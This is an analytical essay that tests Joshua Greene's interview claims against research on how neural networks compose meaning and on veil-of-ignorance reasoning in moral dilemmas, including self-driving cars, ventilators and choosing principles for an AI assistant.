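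The network also kept using its shortcut whenever the answer was on the first line, and followed the chain only when it wasn't. Greene contrasted statistical association with real composition, but this network learned both through the same statistical training, with composition building on association. A test halfway through training would have shown that the network relied on crude associations, but a prediction that more training wouldn't help would have been wrong.

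A small network trained on toy programs doesn't show how a large language model handles sentences about dogs and cats. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether four older models, trained only to predict words, represented the agent of a sentence (who acted) and the patient (who was acted on). They measured how similar the models' internal activity was for different sentences. For all four, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer". People rated them the other way round. But a classifier using a single attention head in BERT, one of the four models, could tell whether two sentences had the same agent and patient 79% of the time, across 12 grammatical constructions. The models encoded the roles, but the roles had little influence on their overall representation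 of a sentence.

### Do transformers represent sentences as the brain does?

If so, a model and a brain should treat the same sentences as similar. James Fodor (not the philosopher Jerry Fodor), Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, tested this by having 30 people read 108 sentences in a high-powered (7-tesla) fMRI scanner. The sentences formed six groups of 18. Those in a group shared most of their words, but some swapped the roles, so that the director brought the equipment to the cameraman, for example, rather than the cameraman bringing it to the director. For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then correlated the two measures.

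Across all 5,778 pairs, every model had a positive correlation with the brain, and the differences were fairly small. Most of those pairs have different words, so even a model that ignores word order can tell them apart. The 918 pairs within the groups are the real test, and in the brain's language areas they gave these results:

| Type of model | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
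| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 |
| Separate representation for each role | 0.070 |

The transformers did better than the model that ignores word order but worse than the two that encode sentence structure explicitly. The most successful model keeps the agent, the patient and other roles separate, much as Greene says the brain does. But Fodor and colleagues relied on a transformer, GPT-4, to work out which word had which role for that model.

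The result is good evidence that these transformers' sentence representations give less weight to roles than the brain does. It is weak evidence about what the brain does instead, since even the best correlation was only 0.07. It is also weak evidence of how well transformers understand sentences. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings of the difficult pairs had a correlation of 0.84 with those of a separate group of 502 people, higher than for any other model. Those people's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, so a model's failure to match the brain data can't show that it got the meaning wrong.

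Other studies have found that language models predict brain activity well, but many of them used ordinary text, in which differences between individual words can account for most of that success. Brouwer (2025), in *Mapping meaning in the brain's language*, argues that the representations researchers use to map meaning in the brain do not model how words combine, and that how the brain represents combined meanings is still "largely uncharted territory". Greene's guess that neural networks did not capture human composition well therefore still looks reasonable as a claim about brains, though it is now a poor guide to what networks can do.

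### Does understanding need grounding?

The network in Wu and colleagues' study learned to bind letters to digits in programs, even though neither referred to anything. Composition therefore does not depend on grounding, which would connect the word "apple" to apples. Greene could be wrong about the limits of neural networks and still be right that understanding has to start from perception.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs that connection. According to Denning and colleagues, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are among those who argue that models trained only on text do not understand language because they cannot link it to anything outside language. This is the dictionary problem that Greene raised. Denning and colleagues reply that in people, one brain system processes language while others handle perception, common sense and logic, so a model could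 understand sentences as language without those other abilities. They think a fair test is whether the model grasps the kinds of meaning closely tied to language, such as who did what to whom.

Text can teach a great deal of meaning. Much of what you know about the word "uncle" is that it means a parent's brother, which you could learn from a book. You could also learn from a book that apples are sweeter than lemons, though it is harder to see how you could learn what sweetness is like that way. But the reply from Denning and colleagues doesn't really answer Greene, who was talking about thought and general intelligence. If perception is part of thinking rather than part of language, a model without perception could still lack something that AGI needs.

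The way engineers build vision-language models is a more direct challenge to Greene, who said that AGI has to *start* with grounded cognition. Ling and colleagues describe the usual design, which starts with a language model and then adds a component that converts images into a form the language model can use. Children learn in the reverse order, yet the best of these systems can tell a rabbit chasing a tiger from a tiger chasing a rabbit. Learning language first might explain why the models are biased toward a likely sentence over what the picture shows, although Ling and colleagues did not compare them with any that learned to see first. They did find that further training on such pictures reduced the bias.

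These systems do not show that text is enough, either. Greene's minimum includes recognizing a scene in an image, so a model that has processed only text fails it by definition. The vision-language models all learned from both pictures and text, so their scores can't show how much the pictures contributed to their understanding of text.

Greene's idea of grounding included physical interaction as well as pictures, but none of these studies tested what a model would gain from handling objects.

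## Does reasoning behind a veil of ignorance lead people to favour the greater good?

In the second half of the Future of Life Institute interview, Greene discussed moral decisions that affect a whole group. The main example was a self-driving car that will kill nine people unless it swerves into a concrete wall, which would kill its only passenger. The question is whether people would approve of a policy that makes cars swerve.

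Before answering, you imagine that you have an equal chance of being any of these ten people. You would then have a 9/10 chance of living if the car swerves and a 1/10 chance if it doesn't. Greene said that almost everyone who thinks only of themselves wants it to swerve. This is a version of the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which you choose without knowing which of the affected people you will be.

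If you are equally likely to be anyone in the group, your chance of living is the fraction of the group that lives. It follows arithmetically that the selfish choice is always the one that saves the most lives. Greene wanted to know whether making the selfish choice first would change people's answers to the ordinary moral question.

### Two questions instead of one

Nine months after the episode, Huang, Greene and Bazerman published *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), which describes seven experiments with 6,261 people. The researchers registered their plans for four of the experiments in advance. People in the veil group first said what they would selfishly want if they didn't know who in a dilemma they would be. They then judged the standard version of the dilemma, with no veil. In the simplest experiments, the comparison group judged only the standard version.

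The veil group gave more utilitarian answers in all four kinds of case:

- In the footbridge case, the veil gave people a 5/6 chance of living if someone pushed the stranger to save the other five.
- A medical case involved taking oxygen from one patient to save nine others.
- The car case was the one Greene described.
- The donation case used real money. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), $200 could cure either two people in India or one American of blindness, and the veil gave people a 2/3 chance of being one of the Indians.

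The donation result is valuable because the other three cases only asked people what they approved of.

Greene thought that people in the veil group "do a bit of kind of philosophizing". They notice that they wanted the car to swerve when they couldn't favor themselves, and they take that as a reason to approve of swerving even if it still makes them uncomfortable.

But the exercise also makes people think about numbers, probabilities and other people's situations, and any of these might change their answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with 735 people by reversing the odds for a comparison group, who imagined a 9/10 chance of being the passenger and a 1/10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. The comparison group did similar arithmetic and considered the same two roles, but without an equal chance of being each person. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers than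 the comparison group.

This control could itself make the veil look more effective than it was. With reversed odds, the selfish choice is for the car to go straight, so many people in the comparison group had probably already said they wanted that. If they then tried to be consistent, their later answers would have become less utilitarian. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the influence of an earlier answer on a later one, cannot explain their results, but the reversed-odds experiment alone would not have shown that.

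### Who gets the last ventilator?

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, used a dilemma in which people's own age might bias them. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and a 25-year-old moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, so it will add either 15 or 55 years of life. Behind the veil, you have an equal chance of being either patient, so you gain an average of 7.5 years if the older patient gets the ventilator and 27.5 if the younger one does.

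In the first study, which analyzed 414 people, 53% of the comparison group and 66% of the veil group found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. In the second, the figures were 53% and 61%. The paper's abstract gives the size of the second study as 1,276, but that was the target, and the main analysis covered 1,256 people. This study was also large enough to compare age groups. The table shows how many people in each group found it acceptable to favor the younger patient:

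| Age | No veil, passed comprehension checks | Veil, passed comprehension checks | No veil, everyone | Veil, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 47% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 33% | 55% |

Older people's opposition to favoring the young reversed in the veil group, but the 62% comes from only 37 people. Another 37 older people in that group failed a comprehension check, compared with nine of the 82 in the comparison group. The veil group had to pass two checks rather than one, and Huang and colleagues expected the exercise to work only on people who paid attention. Still, the last column better indicates what would happen if a hospital asked its older patients or staff to do the exercise. The change is large there too, though the true figure could be slightly below half.

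Younger people's answers hardly changed, even though about a third of them opposed favoring the younger patient, so their support could have risen. The veil therefore seems to have reduced the effect of people's own age rather than making everyone more utilitarian. Age still had some effect on answers to the selfish question, where 82% of the youngest group and 58% of the oldest wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient.

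### Rawls's veil or Harsanyi's?

In the interview, Greene explained Rawls's idea by asking which society you would choose if you were going to be "randomly slotted" into it. This is closer to the version proposed by the economist John Harsanyi. If there are *n* people with levels of well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and you have an equal chance of being each of them, your expected well-being is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

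A selfish person would choose the society with the highest average. If the number of people is fixed, that society also has the highest total, so selfishness behind Harsanyi's veil leads to utilitarianism.

Rawls did not let people know the probabilities, so they could not calculate this average. He thought they would use a rule called maximin, which means choosing the society whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other. They would also insist on equal basic liberties before considering anyone's economic advantage. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes this caution to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity. Rawls thought maximin suited choosing the basic structure of the society you would live in, but he did not recommend it for everyday decisions.

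In the car case, the worst position is death whether or not the car swerves, so maximin gives no answer. The equal chances make swerving the selfish choice. In the ventilator case, maximin agrees with utilitarianism if you compare whole lives, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. Neither case can show whether people care more about the total or about whoever is worst off.

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 239 Italians a choice that can. A self-driving car with one passenger is about to hit a group of three pedestrians, and it can do one of three things. The table shows each person's chance of survival, the expected number of survivors, and how many people chose each option behind two kinds of veil:

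| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors | Chosen, roles hidden | Chosen, roles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 | 4% | 6% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 | 64% | 52% |
| Protect the worst-off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 | 33% | 42% |

Bruno and colleagues based one veil of ignorance on Rawls and another on Harsanyi. In the Rawls version, people saw four survival chances for each option but not which one belonged to the passenger. The Harsanyi version showed the roles. Bruno and colleagues expected more people to protect the worst-off when the roles were hidden, but more did so when the roles were shown. However, everyone had seen the two versions in the same order. When Bruno and colleagues varied the order in a second study of 76 people, they found no significant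 difference between the veils.

Neither version really tested Rawls's veil, because both told people that they had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. More importantly, a third or more of the people in the first study and more than half in the second chose to protect the worst-off. Bruno and colleagues describe that option's expected utility as "just below" that of saving the most people, but the difference is 0.9 lives per crash. If you had an equal chance of being any of the four people, that option would cut your chance of survival from 74.5% to 52%. Evidently, many people behind a veil will accept considerably fewer expected survivors to avoid leaving someone with almost no chance, an option that Greene's car case did not offer.

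### Is it enough to imagine both roles?

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, argue that people need only consider everyone's perspective to become more utilitarian, and that impartial odds are not what changes their minds. They object that the 2019 experiments told people to answer selfishly and made the utilitarian option less risky. In their own work, people learned that they had a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. These people also became more utilitarian, though nobody had told them to be selfish.

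The objection about risk is weak. A 9/10 chance of living is better than a 1/10 chance whether you enjoy risk or hate it, so attitudes to risk make no difference to the selfish choice. The objection about selfishness only partly applies, because Huang and colleagues compared the moral judgments people made afterwards. But the new results suggest that people can become more utilitarian without first working out which option is best for themselves. That fits the 2021 ventilator paper, which says that perspective-taking may contribute to the effect. Perspective-taking probably isn't the whole explanation, because the people who received reversed odds also imagined both roles.

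Their experiments also address a problem that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan identified in the 2016 paper that Greene took the car case from. People thought the most moral cars were those that minimize deaths, but they wanted to buy cars that protect their passengers. Martin and colleagues point out that the 2016 experiments asked people to imagine being passengers but never pedestrians, although every car owner is sometimes a pedestrian. When people considered both roles, they became more willing to buy the cars they thought were moral.

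### Is a different answer a better one?

The experiments show that people change their answers, but don't show whether the new answers are right. Greene acknowledged this in the interview and gave two reasons someone might welcome the change. They may already think, as Greene does, that consequences are what matter, or they may trust the procedure and accept whatever result it gives.

The first reason cannot persuade anyone who rejects utilitarianism. The second is not much better, because the equal chances guarantee that the selfish choice saves the most lives. For example, if a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, and you had an equal chance of being any of the six, the killing would give you a 5/6 chance of living. Most people would conclude that the veil had left something out, such as a person's right not to be killed for their organs, rather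 than that surgeons should do this.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings further support consequentialist ethics. This is doubtful, because the exercise assumes much of what a critic would dispute. The ventilator paper says, more modestly, that experiments cannot settle the moral question, but that the veil offers a transparent standard to people who already consider it fair. That standard would not always favor the same group. For example, older people are in more danger from COVID-19, so the veil could favor vaccinating them first.

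### Deep pragmatism

Greene has another answer to the surgeon example, though the interview applies this reasoning only to cars. If hospitals killed healthy people for their organs, people would avoid hospitals and more of them might die as a result, which a utilitarian also has to count. Greene calls this approach "deep pragmatism", meaning utilitarianism practiced with allowance for people's biases, limits and motivation. He hoped the name would stop people from picturing utilitarians walking around with spreadsheets and "lousy estimates of the greater good", but admitted it had not caught on.

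Greene agreed with Bonnefon and colleagues that requiring self-driving cars to minimize deaths in every crash could backfire. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 400 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that making them sacrifice their passengers when necessary would prevent another 10. If that policy led one person in ten to keep driving an ordinary car, about 40 of the 400 lives would be lost. Not requiring the cars to sacrifice their passengers could therefore save more people overall, even if more people died in some crashes.

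Greene made the same argument about charity. Someone who gives everything away may do a lot of good, but most people will find this admirable but too extreme to copy. Giving 10% is a norm that can spread, and children who grow up with it may keep it or raise it to 15%. If incomes are equal, eleven people who give 10% donate more than one person who gives everything. Perry had suggested changing the culture to remove people's arbitrary partiality. Greene preferred to ask how to make progress without turning people into "alien beings who are completely impartial", and concluded that we should spread "the best norms that are spreadable".

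This is sensible advice, but following it requires predicting what people will accept. Someone who doesn't want to give more than 10% has a motive to predict that nobody else will either. What people accept can also change. If Martin and colleagues are right, people who imagine being pedestrians become more willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them as passengers, so a policy that seems unlikely to spread today might spread after public discussion.

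### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Choosing a rule for a car to follow in a crash is a simple case of choosing principles for an AI system when people disagree. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil for this purpose at DeepMind. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people in total.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. The participant chose the principle the assistant would follow, which was either to collect as many trees as possible by helping in the fields that already had the most, or to help the most disadvantaged players. The veil group chose before learning which field was theirs, and the comparison group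 chose afterwards.

| Study | People | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off, veil against no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. At an odds ratio of 2.6, if half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would do so.

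Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new position and asked if they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the comparison group. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle, which was to collect as many trees as possible. Among those who had chosen it and would now gain by switching, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the comparison group kept it.

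The veil group mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in which principle people chose behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk. This is weaker evidence about motives than it looks, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that choice fair. The fourth study is puzzling because people behind the veil still tended to help the worst-off when they knew that the others were programs, which cannot benefit from trees. The word "disadvantaged" may have influenced them. The effect was no longer significant in the fifth study, which left out the descriptions, but that study was small.

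These results conflict with the idea that the veil leads people to favor the greater good, if that means the largest total. Participants had an equal chance of getting each field, so maximizing the total number of trees would have maximized their expected bonus. Harsanyi's selfish chooser would have done this, but most people behind the veil did not. A utilitarian could reply that extra trees do more good for someone who has few, so maximizing trees is not the same as maximizing well-being, but this is not very convincing when the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50.

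The participants all lived in the United Kingdom and had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments on dividing wealth, people preferred a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then favours a higher total. Their own participants did not have that option, so the study does not show how much of the total people would want an AI system to give up to help the worst-off.
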